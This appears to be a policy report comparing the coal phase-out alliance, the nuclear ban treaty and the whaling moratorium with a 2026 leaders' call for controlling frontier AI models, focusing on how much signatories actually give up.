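The alliance's 65 national members produced 11% of the world's coal power in 2025, according to *Powering Past Coal Alliance* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026), an assessment for the German think tank NewClimate Institute. Its members had 4.4% of coal capacity in 2019. China and India, the two largest coal users, have not joined and have no plans to phase out coal power.

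Hoppe and Scheewel list several estimates of what the alliance could save, which seem at first to contradict each other. Jewell and colleagues' estimate is a total of 1.6 billion tonnes over three decades. Kuramochi and colleagues (2024) estimated that an early coal phase-out by all signatories would save 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2030. At that rate, members would save Jewell and colleagues' three-decade total in about 14 months.

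The later estimate covers a larger alliance and assumes that members close their plants early enough to meet net-zero goals. It shows what full compliance could achieve, while Jewell and colleagues counted only closures that members had promised. Roelfsema and colleagues (2026) estimated a potential reduction of 2.3 billion tonnes a year for a group of energy initiatives that includes the alliance. Muttitt and colleagues (2023) examined a scenario in which coal declined only as fast as the alliance's timetable requires, with a 2050 deadline outside the OECD. In that scenario, emissions fell faster in rich countries, but total global emissions up to 2045 were higher.

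Hoppe and Scheewel also found that coal's share of electricity has fallen faster in signatory countries. Averaging their figures for ten large signatories gives a drop of about 1.4 percentage points a year between 2017 and 2025, compared with 0.3 points in ten large countries outside the alliance.

This comparison is weak evidence that membership helped. South Korea counts as a signatory, but nearly all of its decline came before it joined in November 2025. The United States had also been cutting coal power for years before joining. Coal's share also fell quickly in some countries outside the alliance, including Australia (2.3 points a year, faster than in any of the ten signatories except the Netherlands) and China (1.6 points a year).

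### The United States is still on the list

The United States joined the alliance in December 2023, at the COP28 climate summit. Eight months earlier, it and Japan had blocked the G7 from setting a date for ending coal power, Enerdata reported. The American pledge also gave no date for closing existing plants. Alden Meyer of the think tank E3G, which hosts the alliance's secretariat, nevertheless said the country was "putting its money where its mouth is", according to Fortune (2023).

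President Donald Trump's administration has since worked to keep coal plants open. In June 2026 it ordered a plant in Orlando, Florida, to keep running past its planned 2025 retirement, citing a shortage of power plants and the spread of data centres (Green, *Trump Administration Emergency Order to Keep Florida Coal Plant Running*, 2026). It issued similar emergency orders for Indiana in August (US Department of Energy, *Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating*, 2026). *Coal Costs Americans*, a tracker run by the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, counts 90 of the 184 plants still operating as benefiting from federal orders, money or exemptions from pollution rules.

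The alliance still listed the United States as a member in mid-2026, and Hoppe and Scheewel counted it as a signatory. Including it makes the alliance look much larger. Coal provides about 17% of American electricity, roughly 750 terawatt-hours a year, or 7% of the world's coal power. The other 64 members together generate only about 4%.

The American government has not needed to withdraw from the alliance, because the pledge has not constrained it. It can order coal plants to stay open without facing a penalty or giving up its membership. In practice, the pledge ended when the president changed, but the alliance's membership figures still include the United States.

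### Has joining changed anyone's policy?

Because of the selection effect, membership statistics alone cannot show whether joining changed a country's policy. A better test would compare each member's progress before and after joining with that of similar countries that stayed out. Suppose two countries were each cutting coal's share by 2 percentage points a year. If one joined and sped up to 3 points while the other stayed at 2, membership might explain the difference. But a new government might have joined the alliance and sped up the closures for its own reasons.

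The simulation also cannot show whether diplomatic pressure and example work, because it gives them no direct effect. In Bi and colleagues' equation, a country's chance of joining depends on its coal share and income, with no term for how many others have joined. One country's closures can still affect another through fuel prices and technology costs.

Individual cases give more direct evidence, and Hoppe and Scheewel describe two that support opposite conclusions. Morocco joined the alliance in 2023, when coal supplied over 60% of its electricity and it had no phase-out date. Two years later it promised to end coal power by 2040 if it received enough international support, or during the 2040s without it. Experts credited the commitment directly to its membership.

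Morocco is the best evidence that joining can change a member's plans, because it had a lot of coal to give up and set its 2040 date for closing coal plants only after joining. But it had already promised in 2021 to build no new coal plants, and the 2040 date depends on other countries' money. Morocco has yet to show that it will close the plants on time.

Germany joined the alliance in 2019, after a government commission had already proposed ending coal power by 2038. Parliament adopted that date the next year. Hoppe and Scheewel concluded that Germans had negotiated the phase-out mainly among themselves and that membership did not speed it up. The alliance admitted Germany even though 2038 is eight years after its deadline for rich countries. New Zealand and Norway, also members, do not mention a coal phase-out in their latest national climate plans.

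Alliance members may have influenced South Korea while it was still outside the alliance. Several of its provinces and cities, including South Chungcheong, a centre of coal power, joined years before the national government did. In 2021 the British ambassador publicly urged the government to follow them, and British and Canadian climate envoys called on it to set a phase-out date. The government joined four years later. Diplomacy could have contributed, but so could domestic politics and cheaper renewable energy, and the long delay makes their effects hard to separate.

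### Do early members make it easier for others?

Defenders of the alliance can argue that its early members matter because they make it cheaper for other countries to give up coal. By buying wind turbines, solar panels and batteries, they help manufacturers expand and cut prices. They also learn how to run a power grid without coal and can teach others. Britain got almost 40% of its electricity from coal in the early 2010s and closed its last coal plant in September 2024, so other governments can now study how a large economy ended coal power.

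Early buyers of clean technology have helped later ones. German subsidies in the 2000s, for example, created much of the early demand that made solar panels cheaper. Those subsidies came before the alliance existed and did not require a coal pledge. Coal power in OECD countries has halved since 2015, according to the Government of Canada's *Powering Past Coal Alliance*, but that decline also began before the alliance did.

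Bi and colleagues' model includes this kind of learning, but wind and solar use in countries outside the alliance rose by less than 1%, whether or not China joined. Within the alliance, wind and solar replaced most of the lost coal after 2035 only if China joined. In the model at least, the early members were too small to start a worldwide shift by themselves.

The alliance also tries to lower costs directly by helping countries plan and find finance. Canada, Britain, Germany, Sweden and Bloomberg Philanthropies pay for its work. The alliance hosts a Coal Transition Commission, which France chairs with Indonesia, a major coal user that has not joined the alliance. This has given the alliance a working relationship with Indonesia, although coal's share of the country's electricity was still rising between 2017 and 2025.

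Hoppe and Scheewel credit the alliance with a significant role in making it normal for governments to set end dates for coal. Members without coal plants can help by adding their names and speaking at summits, but they cannot show others how to close a plant, and they create little demand for the technology that replaces coal. The argument that early members cut costs for later ones therefore applies much more to Britain and Denmark than to Tuvalu.

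## Bans on nuclear weapons and whaling led by states with little to give up

States without nuclear weapons wrote the 2017 treaty that bans them, and states without whaling fleets supplied most of the votes for the 1982 ban on commercial whaling. The whaling ban cut the world's catch by more than 90% within about eight years. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear treaty, and the number of warheads available for use has grown since 2017.

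### Who joined the nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It also forbids them to host another country's weapons or help anyone else do what the treaty bans. Governments adopted it at the United Nations on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, a NATO member that hosts American nuclear bombs, voted against, and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks.

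The treaty took effect in January 2021. By the end of 2025 it had 74 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it (Norwegian People's Aid, *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*, 2026). Tonga's accession brought the total to 100 (The Simons Foundation, *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty*). nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026) gives a later count of 101, just over half of the 197 states that could join. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks*, 2026).

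The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons attracts states with little to give up at least as strongly as the fossil fuel bloc does. Norwegian People's Aid judged that 152 states already behaved as the treaty requires in 2025, so at least 53 of them complied without having signed. It found 43 states whose conduct conflicted with the treaty, and none of them was a party. Nearly all members had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and 60 of the 74 parties also belonged to regional nuclear-free zones. By joining, most of them gave up only the option of being protected by an ally's nuclear weapons. South Africa and Kazakhstan once had nuclear weapons on their soil, but these were gone by the end of the 1990s, long before the treaty existed.

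Fifteen of the 18 states in the fossil fuel table have signed or joined the nuclear ban. Of the other three, Pakistan has nuclear weapons and votes against the treaty. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia both rely on the United States for their defence, so joining could mean giving something up. The Marshall Islands has stayed out even though the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there, which would seem to give it as strong a reason as any to join.

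### What survey experiments found

Supporters hope the treaty will work mainly through stigma, by making voters see nuclear weapons as shameful. In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020) tested how well public support for the treaty survives official criticism. They surveyed 1,333 people in Japan in August 2019. Everyone first read a paragraph about the treaty's aims and the number of countries that had negotiated it. About a fifth then said whether Japan should join. The rest read one of four arguments against joining before they answered.

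Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, ran a parallel experiment on 1,219 Americans. The table gives its effects as reproduced from the original data in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* by Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), who found no coding errors that undermined the results.

| Argument against joining | Change in American support (percentage points) |
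|---|---|
| Security: the country needs nuclear weapons for protection | −17.0 |
| Institutions: the treaty has weak verification and enforcement | −19.1 |
| Norms: the treaty could undermine the NPT | −8.4 |
| Group pressure: most people like you oppose the treaty | −10.4 |

Each estimate has a margin of error of about nine points, so the effect of the norms argument could be close to zero. Among Americans who read no argument against the treaty, 72% of women and 58% of men backed joining, or roughly 65% overall. A 19-point drop would reduce overall support to about 46%. The arguments did little to change people's broader views of nuclear weapons.

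In Japan, 75% of those who read no argument wanted to join and 17.7% were opposed. Support was between 72% and 75% in the other four groups. With about 265 people in each group, chance could produce a difference of around seven points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. It would probably have detected an effect as large as that of the security or institutions argument in the United States.

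Baron and colleagues concluded that Japan's leaders "cannot hide from" the treaty. But every participant read about the treaty, so neither experiment can show whether its existence made people more hostile to nuclear weapons. Participants also saw a single argument once, with no rebuttal, while a real debate over joining would last months and involve both sides.

Japanese leaders have so far resisted public opinion without much trouble. In a 2021 poll, 71% of the public favoured joining the nuclear ban treaty, compared with 28% of members of parliament, according to APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW*. The government has declined even to observe the treaty's meetings. *Mixed Message*, an article on Nippon.com, reports that in February 2025 Japan's foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, explained this by citing the growing divide between states that rely on deterrence and those that reject it.

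The public's support may also be weaker than the 75% figure suggests. In a 2023 survey of 1,200 Japanese people, nearly 67% called disarmament a high priority for foreign policy, but about 87% considered the American alliance critical to national security, and a similar share valued the nuclear umbrella (Akiyama, 2026, in *Talking Points*). In a survey of more than 27,000 people in 24 countries, between 68% and 85% in each country backed joining the ban, but only 31% of all respondents wanted the United States to cut its arsenal unilaterally (VCDNP, *Global Public Views on Nuclear Deterrence and Nuclear Disarmament*, 2025). In about a third of the countries, a clear majority wanted their own government to acquire nuclear weapons or build more.

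People give up nothing by telling a pollster they support a ban, so these majorities are weak evidence that they would accept one in practice. Many respondents may imagine that everyone would disarm together. Most Dutch people, for example, want to join the ban only if nuclear-armed states or other NATO members also join.

### Investors left and then came back

The treaty's supporters also hoped that banks and pension funds would stop financing the companies that build nuclear weapons. For a few years, there were signs that this was happening. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in these companies. By 2024, 260 financial institutions had significant investments in them or lent them money, a quarter fewer than when the treaty took effect, according to a count by the peace group PAX and ICAN, the main campaign for the treaty (Muñoz, *260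 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*).

The number then rose by about 15% in a year, to 301 in September 2025 (The Standard's *Investments in nuclear weapons production surge*). Investors held over $709 billion in the companies' shares and bonds, more than $195 billion (about 38%) above the previous count, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Investing in the Arms Race*. Some of this increase probably came from share prices rising as governments rearmed. The new count also covers 25 companies instead of 24.

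Even the earlier fall may not have slowed weapons production. An investor who sells shares has to find a buyer, so the company just gets a different owner. Its main customers are governments, which pay for missiles out of taxes. Divestment could raise weapons makers' costs if enough lenders refused to deal with them to make borrowing difficult, but banks still provided them with just under $300 billion in loans and underwriting.

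### Allied governments stayed away

Thirty-three states have no nuclear weapons but rely on those of an ally, mostly the United States. If these "umbrella states" joined the nuclear ban treaty, nuclear-armed governments would lose bases, partners for military exercises and political support. The Netherlands attended the 2017 negotiations partly because its parliament insisted. Germany, Norway and a few other umbrella states observed the first two meetings of the treaty's members, in 2022 and 2023.

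The pressure from their allies has been stronger. Baron and colleagues noted that the United States urged Japan to stay out of both the negotiations and the treaty. None of the 31 umbrella states that voted against the treaty at the UN in 2025 attended the third meeting of its members that March. Norwegian People's Aid linked their absence to the tense security situation in Europe. Sweden voted to adopt the treaty in 2017 but never signed it. It joined NATO in 2024 and now votes against the treaty.

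NATO governments say that joining the ban would be incompatible with NATO membership. European Leadership Network's *At cross purposes?* (2026) disputes this, noting that New Zealand and the Philippines have joined and still cooperate militarily with the United States. However, after New Zealand refused port visits by American warships in the 1980s under its anti-nuclear policy, the United States suspended its treaty obligation to defend the country. New Zealand kept the policy anyway, which makes it one of the few members to have shown commitment by accepting a loss, although it did so more than 30 years before the ban treaty existed.

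### Warheads and the 2026 review conference

The nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 9,272 warheads available for military use in 2017 and 9,745 in early 2026, an increase of about 5%. Their total stock, which includes retired warheads, fell by 144 in the year to early 2026, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled some of their retired warheads. Norwegian People's Aid found that China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals in 2025. In March 2026 France announced the first increase in its arsenal in decades.

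Arsenals might have grown even faster without the treaty, but the nuclear-armed states' decisions show no sign of that. The number of warheads later fell from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 14,000, mostly through agreements and parallel cuts by Washington and Moscow, which each gained from the other's restraint.

The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that they adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed creating a trust fund to pay for it. Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts"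 and called on all other states to join the treaty.

The members of the older NPT include five nuclear-armed states and most of the countries that want them to disarm. Disputes hampered their review conference that spring (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The ban treaty's members could agree more easily because the governments that would have objected were absent. Victim assistance is the part of the treaty that these members can carry out by themselves, but they had not settled who would pay for it.

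Supporters reply that nine years is too short a time to judge the ban. Norwegian People's Aid argues that every new member adds to the political pressure and that weapons treaties take time to gain authority. Since the pandemic, ratifications of the ban have grown at roughly the same pace as those of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention did at the same age, though the total is lower. But member counts don't show that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union belonged to both of those earlier treaties from the day they took effect.

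The 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines is a better precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and the United States has used hardly any since 1991. Stigma probably contributed. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines look useful again, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty.

If a stigma against nuclear weapons were slowly building, early signs of it should accumulate. Two signs appeared, when investors withdrew and umbrella states observed the treaty's meetings, but both have since reversed. The war in Ukraine probably explains the reversals better than any flaw in the treaty. Supporters could still be right about the next 30 years, but only if governments keep feeling ashamed of nuclear weapons even when they are frightened.

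### How non-whaling states won the 1982 vote

Whaling has a longer record. In 1946 the main whaling countries signed a convention that set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), partly to allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". States that did not hunt whales had an advantage from the start, because any government could join, even if it had no whaling ships. To do so, it had to write to the United States, which keeps the convention's records, and pay an annual contribution.

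Members of the International Whaling Commission set catch limits in a legally binding annex called the Schedule. To change it, they need three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The commission rejected the idea that year by six votes to four, with four abstentions.

Conservation groups then encouraged more non-whaling states to join. The commission grew from 17 members in mid-1978 to 39 by July 1982. That month the Seychelles, which had joined in 1979, proposed setting all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal passed by 25 votes to seven, with five abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so it received 78% of the vote, just above the required 75%.

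Sixteen of the 25 states that voted for the ban had joined since mid-1978. If only the earlier members had voted, the result would have been nine to five, or 64% in favour, and the ban would have failed. The seven opponents (Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union) all had whaling industries. Spain was the main supporter that still had a whaling industry, and most of the others gave up nothing.

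Whaling governments complained that campaigners had packed the commission. Some new members did rely on outside activists. The Seychelles' delegation, for example, included Lyall Watson, a South African-born writer, and Sidney Holt, a British marine biologist. Whalers also objected that the commission's own scientific committee had not recommended a ban covering every species, including the fairly numerous minke whale. The ban's supporters answered that scientists had often overestimated whale numbers, and that the members could review the zero limits once they had better data.

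Japan later recruited members too. It gave fisheries aid to several small states that voted with it, though it denied buying votes. In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a resolution calling the ban no longer necessary, by 33 votes to 32. Antigua and Barbuda, which had voted for the ban in 1982, was on Japan's side by then. States that lose nothing from a ban can change sides without loss, so their votes can be easy to win. But the resolution had no legal force, and Japan was far short of the three-quarters majority needed to lift the ban.

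### The right to object and the American threat

Under the convention, the three-quarters vote did not bind any member that objected within 90 days of being notified of the change to the Schedule. If one government objected, the others got more time to do the same. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, which left them legally free to continue whaling. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Iceland had voted against the ban but did not object, after its parliament decided by a margin of one vote to accept it.

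The United States had two laws that it could use against the objectors:

- **The Pelly Amendment** of 1971 let the president ban fish imports from a country once the commerce secretary had certified that its nationals were undermining an international fishery conservation programme.
- **The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment** of 1979 applied to whaling and left less to choice. Once the secretary had certified a country, the government had to cut that country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half. If the country did not change course within a year, it lost the rest.

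The United States had already used the first law to help bring whaling states into the IWC. In 1978 it certified Chile, Peru and South Korea, which were whaling outside the commission. South Korea joined that December, and Chile and Peru followed in 1979.

Japan was especially exposed to the second law because its fleet caught around a million tonnes of fish a year in American waters, mostly off Alaska, and that catch was worth several times as much as its whaling. In November 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would end commercial whaling by 1988 and the United States would not certify it in the meantime. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required certification, and won in the lower courts. In June 1986 the Supreme Court ruled for the US government by five votes to four. Japan formally withdrew its objection the next day.

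The Soviet Union resisted for longer. The United States certified it in 1985 and halved its fishing quota, and Soviet commercial whaling ended in 1987. Norway, certified in 1986, announced that it would suspend its hunt after the 1987 season.

The threat soon lost much of its force. Japan had given up its objection to protect its access to Alaskan fish, but American fishing companies wanted the fish for themselves. By 1988 the government had cut Japan's quota to almost nothing, regardless of whaling. When the United States certified Japan that year over a new whaling programme, it had hardly any quota left to take away. President Ronald Reagan could still have banned Japanese fish imports but chose not to, and no later president has imposed an import ban over whaling.

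### Catches before and after

The table gives rounded figures for whales killed by the four largest remaining commercial whalers. It includes hunts under scientific permits but leaves out subsistence hunting by indigenous communities, which the ban allows.

| Country | Early 1980s, per year | 1990 | Early 2020s, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | More than 4,000 | 330 | 300 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
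| Norway | 1,900 | 5 | 500 |
| Iceland | 450 | 0 | 0 to 150 |

Whalers worldwide, including subsistence hunters, killed roughly 14,000 whales a year in the early 1980s and fewer than 1,000 in 1990. The annual total is now usually a little above 1,000.

Norway never withdrew its objection, so it can legally hunt minke whales while remaining a member of the IWC. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The United States certified it again, but President Bill Clinton imposed no sanctions. Norwegian whalers usually kill far fewer whales than their quota allows because few Norwegians buy the meat.

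Iceland kept whaling for research until 1989, when a boycott of Icelandic fish by American and European buyers was hurting its largest export industry. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the commission's whaling ban, and resumed commercial hunting in 2006. Its whalers killed 148 fin whales in 2022 but none in 2024 or 2025.

Japan used another exception, the convention's provision allowing members to issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. It began issuing them in 1987, as it ended its commercial hunt, and the meat went on sale. Catches rose to more than 1,000 in some years, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's main Antarctic programme was not for scientific purposes. Japan then started a smaller programme.

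In September 2018 IWC members voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters. Its exit was a partial defeat for the ban, since its catch also fell from about 640 whales in 2018 to around 300 a year because it had stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

### Was whaling ending anyway?

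Whaling had been shrinking for two decades before the 1982 vote to ban it. The world's catch peaked in the early 1960s at more than 60,000 whales a year. By then, whalers had killed most of the large whales in the Antarctic, and manufacturers could replace whale oil with vegetable oils and petroleum products. Britain stopped Antarctic whaling in 1963 and the Netherlands in 1964. The United States closed its last whaling station in 1971 and Australia in 1978. All four countries voted for the ban after their industries had gone.

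About four-fifths of the fall in whale catches between the early 1960s and 1990 came before the ban. If the catch fell from 66,000 in 1962 to 14,000 in 1982, it shrank by an average of about 7.5% a year, and at that rate it would have been around 7,500 in 1990. The actual catch was under 1,000, so the ban and the American threats may have spared more than 6,500 whales in that year alone.

This estimate is crude and could be too high or too low. Depletion and weak demand might have ended the remaining hunts faster than the earlier trend suggests. But some of the fall before 1982 came from tighter IWC limits, which non-whaling members had helped to pass, rather than from commercial decline. The Soviet Union also hid a large part of its catch for years, so the earlier totals are too low.

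Commercial decline explains the timing less well. In the early 1980s Japanese and Soviet fleets were catching thousands of minke whales a year in the Antarctic, where the species was still plentiful. Norway's coastal hunt was also viable. All these industries stopped or shrank sharply after the vote and the threats, though they had not all run out of whales or customers in the same few years. Norway's return to whaling in 1993 also suggests that it had not stopped in 1987 for lack of a market.

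Over the longer term, falling demand did help the whaling ban last. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s and only a few thousand by the 2010s. Denmark's limits on oil production similarly became easier to keep as its fields aged.

### Why the whaling ban had more effect

States without whaling fleets could change rules that already applied to whaling states. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union had joined the IWC decades earlier, so the new limits covered them unless they formally opted out. The nuclear ban is a separate treaty, so a nuclear-armed state can ignore it without filing an objection or withdrawing. The three-quarters majority needed to change whaling limits made the whaling ban hard to pass, but it has also kept a narrow pro-whaling majority from ending the ban.

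The vote alone would have left the largest whalers free to continue. The United States supplied the penalty, but it needed the small states' votes to do so, because its laws punished countries for undermining an international conservation programme. Once the IWC had set the limits to zero, the United States could treat any commercial hunt as a breach of a rule that 25 governments had supported.

The United States also had little to give up, since its commercial whaling had ended 11 years before the vote. It had influence over whaling states because they wanted access to its fish and its market. It opposes the ban on nuclear weapons, however, and has used its influence to keep allies out. Sanctions over AI would face the same difficulty, because the United States builds AI. The states that back the nuclear ban have no comparable influence over the United States, Russia or China.

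The penalty also had to outweigh what whalers would lose by stopping. Suppose whaling earns a country $50 million a year and its fishing rights in American waters earn $400 million. Losing half of those rights would cost $200 million, so the country would do better to stop whaling if it sees more than a one-in-four chance that the Americans will impose the cut. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment raised that chance by making the cut compulsory after certification. Once the fishing rights disappeared, whaling was again the more profitable choice, and governments that also cared about tradition or national independence had even less reason to stop.

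Nuclear-armed governments believe their weapons protect them from invasion or defeat, so a threat to their trade is unlikely to persuade them to disarm. North Korea has kept building its arsenal under UN sanctions since 2006, even though those sanctions came to cover most of its recorded exports, including coal, textiles and seafood.

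## Declarations on AI by states without frontier labs

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of the most capable AI models. None of the 20 countries has a frontier lab. The United States and China, which host the leading labs, did not sign. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly.

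The appeal asks for less than the nuclear ban or the proposed fossil fuel treaty. Companies would have to test their models and let outsiders check them, but they could keep training new ones.

### What the call asks for

The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is about 250 words long. The Finnish president's office published it with the list of signatories. It contains three numbered demands, which the table splits into six. The text does not specify costs, so the last column is an estimate.

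| Demand | Addressed to | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open safety procedures | AI companies | Frontier labs |
| Compulsory tests before release, and evaluation by outside experts with enough access | AI companies | Frontier labs, through fees, staff time and later releases |
| Common standards | Governments and regional organisations | All participating governments, mainly in officials' time |
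| Shared reports of serious safety incidents | Governments and regional organisations | Governments, which would run the system, and labs, which would have to disclose their failures |
| Expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region | Governments and regional organisations | Richer governments |
| A study of whether to create an international institution that sets standards, makes verification possible and calls states together when AI passes certain levels of capability | UN member states | Almost nobody for the study. If the institution came into being, members would fund it and builder states would face most of the checks |

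Companies can promise to test their models, but only governments can make testing compulsory, and the governments with direct authority over the leading labs did not sign. The signers could require tests for models sold in their own markets, as the European Union already does through its AI Act, which requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Eight of the 20 countries are EU members, so for them the call mostly restates their own law. This is a selection effect, since these governments had accepted such rules before they signed.

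Even interpreted broadly, the demands would cost the signers little. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a regular budget of roughly €440 million a year. If an AI agency had the same budget and split it among members as the UN does, Norway would pay about 0.65%, or around €3 million a year. States with frontier labs, and the labs themselves, would risk far more, because inspectors could delay a valuable product or learn commercial and military secrets.

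The text sets no deadline and names no capability level at which the new institution would act. The signers don't promise to do anything if companies ignore them, or to limit what they themselves train, host or buy. An interviewer on the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change. He conceded that the question was fair, but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries led the research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026).

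### Who signed

Counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. They include Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and both Finland's president and its prime minister. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. Either another country had joined or the article counted Finland twice. The call remains open to other leaders.

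The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Besides the United States and China, Stanciuc names Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, and Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, is based in France.

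Some signers have AI developers, though none at the frontier. Cohere, a Canadian company, sells language models to businesses. Germany has several smaller developers, and a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi trains the Falcon models. The call does not define "frontier", so it is unclear whether the tests would apply to any of these developers. Moldova and Kenya have no comparable companies. The Netherlands trains no leading models but makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

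None of the 18 states in the fossil fuel table signed the AI call, though Kenya, a more recent supporter of the fossil fuel treaty, did. The AI signers are mostly richer than those 18 states. Together they produce roughly 15% of the world's economic output but have little of the world's AI computing power. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries, including Britain, France and Japan, shared the remaining 10%.

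The main risk of signing was probably annoying the United States. Eleven of the 20 countries belong to NATO and rely on the United States for their defence. American pressure helped keep countries in that position out of the nuclear ban, but these eleven still signed the AI call. Støre also criticised Donald Trump publicly, saying in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) that he heard Trump saying only "beating China" mattered. Signing together made it harder for the United States to single out one ally.

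A government could decide to sign very quickly. Støre said he had texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and received the answer "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes. Carney had been working on the subject and has proposed his own global "technology stability" body, so his quick reply does not imply indifference. But a government that expected to lose much by signing would have consulted its finance ministry first.

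### What the signers do at home

Norway has continued to build up its AI industry and armed forces since the launch. On 12 November Micaelsen signed a plan with Britain, set out in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They will explore commercial hosting of computing capacity, new AI chips and the joint development of military AI. The plan also includes cooperation on testing models and on international rules, which fits the second demand of the September call. Like the call, the plan creates no legal obligations.

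Norway was seeking AI investment well before 2026. At a UN internet forum in June 2025, Karianne Tung, then digitalisation minister, highlighted national AI infrastructure, including a new supercomputer, Olivia, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #251 Large Models and Small Player* (2025). A month later, OpenAI announced plans for a data centre near Narvik, in the far north, where hydroelectric power is cheap. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent computing capacity there for about $6.2 billion over five years.

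The Norwegian state also buys frontier AI and owns part of the industry. The managers of its sovereign wealth fund use Anthropic's Claude in their daily work. At the end of 2025 the fund owned a little over 1% of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, a stake worth more than $50 billion. It also holds large stakes in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon.

Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, is building a data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, part of it for OpenAI, and needs American export licences for the chips. MGX, an investment company backed by the emirate, has put money into OpenAI and xAI. Canada's government set aside CA$2 billion for AI computing in 2024 and promised up to CA$240 million of it to Cohere. Estonia began a national programme in 2025 that gives secondary school students access to ChatGPT.

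Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, has argued that Europe must be able to choose its own future in AI. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, she said this would depend on computing capacity, competition and control. President Stubb takes a similar view. When launching the call, he said that countries could compete, cooperate or hold back, and that cooperation was best.

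None of this violates the call, which describes AI as a way to improve lives and strengthen economies. A country can import AI and still want it tested for safety. But it also shows that the signers have no plans to give up AI. Like Norway on oil, they want a rule that applies to everyone and will not restrict themselves first.

Norway may still tighten its rules. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that in October the government was drafting an AI safety strategy. One version of the article's headline quotes a worry that it is hard to know how much to regulate a technology, and another contains a warning that Norway could fall even further behind.

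### What restraint would cost them

A state without a frontier lab can still practise restraint by refusing to build frontier models, buy them, or host data centres that train them, and each refusal involves a different sacrifice.

Refusing data centres would be fairly cheap for Norway. The Microsoft deal is worth about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 0.25% of the country's annual output, and is small beside the state's petroleum income. Much of that money pays for imported chips and goes to foreign investors, and Norway could sell the electricity to other customers. The Emirates would lose far more, since they have made AI central to their plans for life after oil. Either country could easily reverse its refusal, and the company could build elsewhere.

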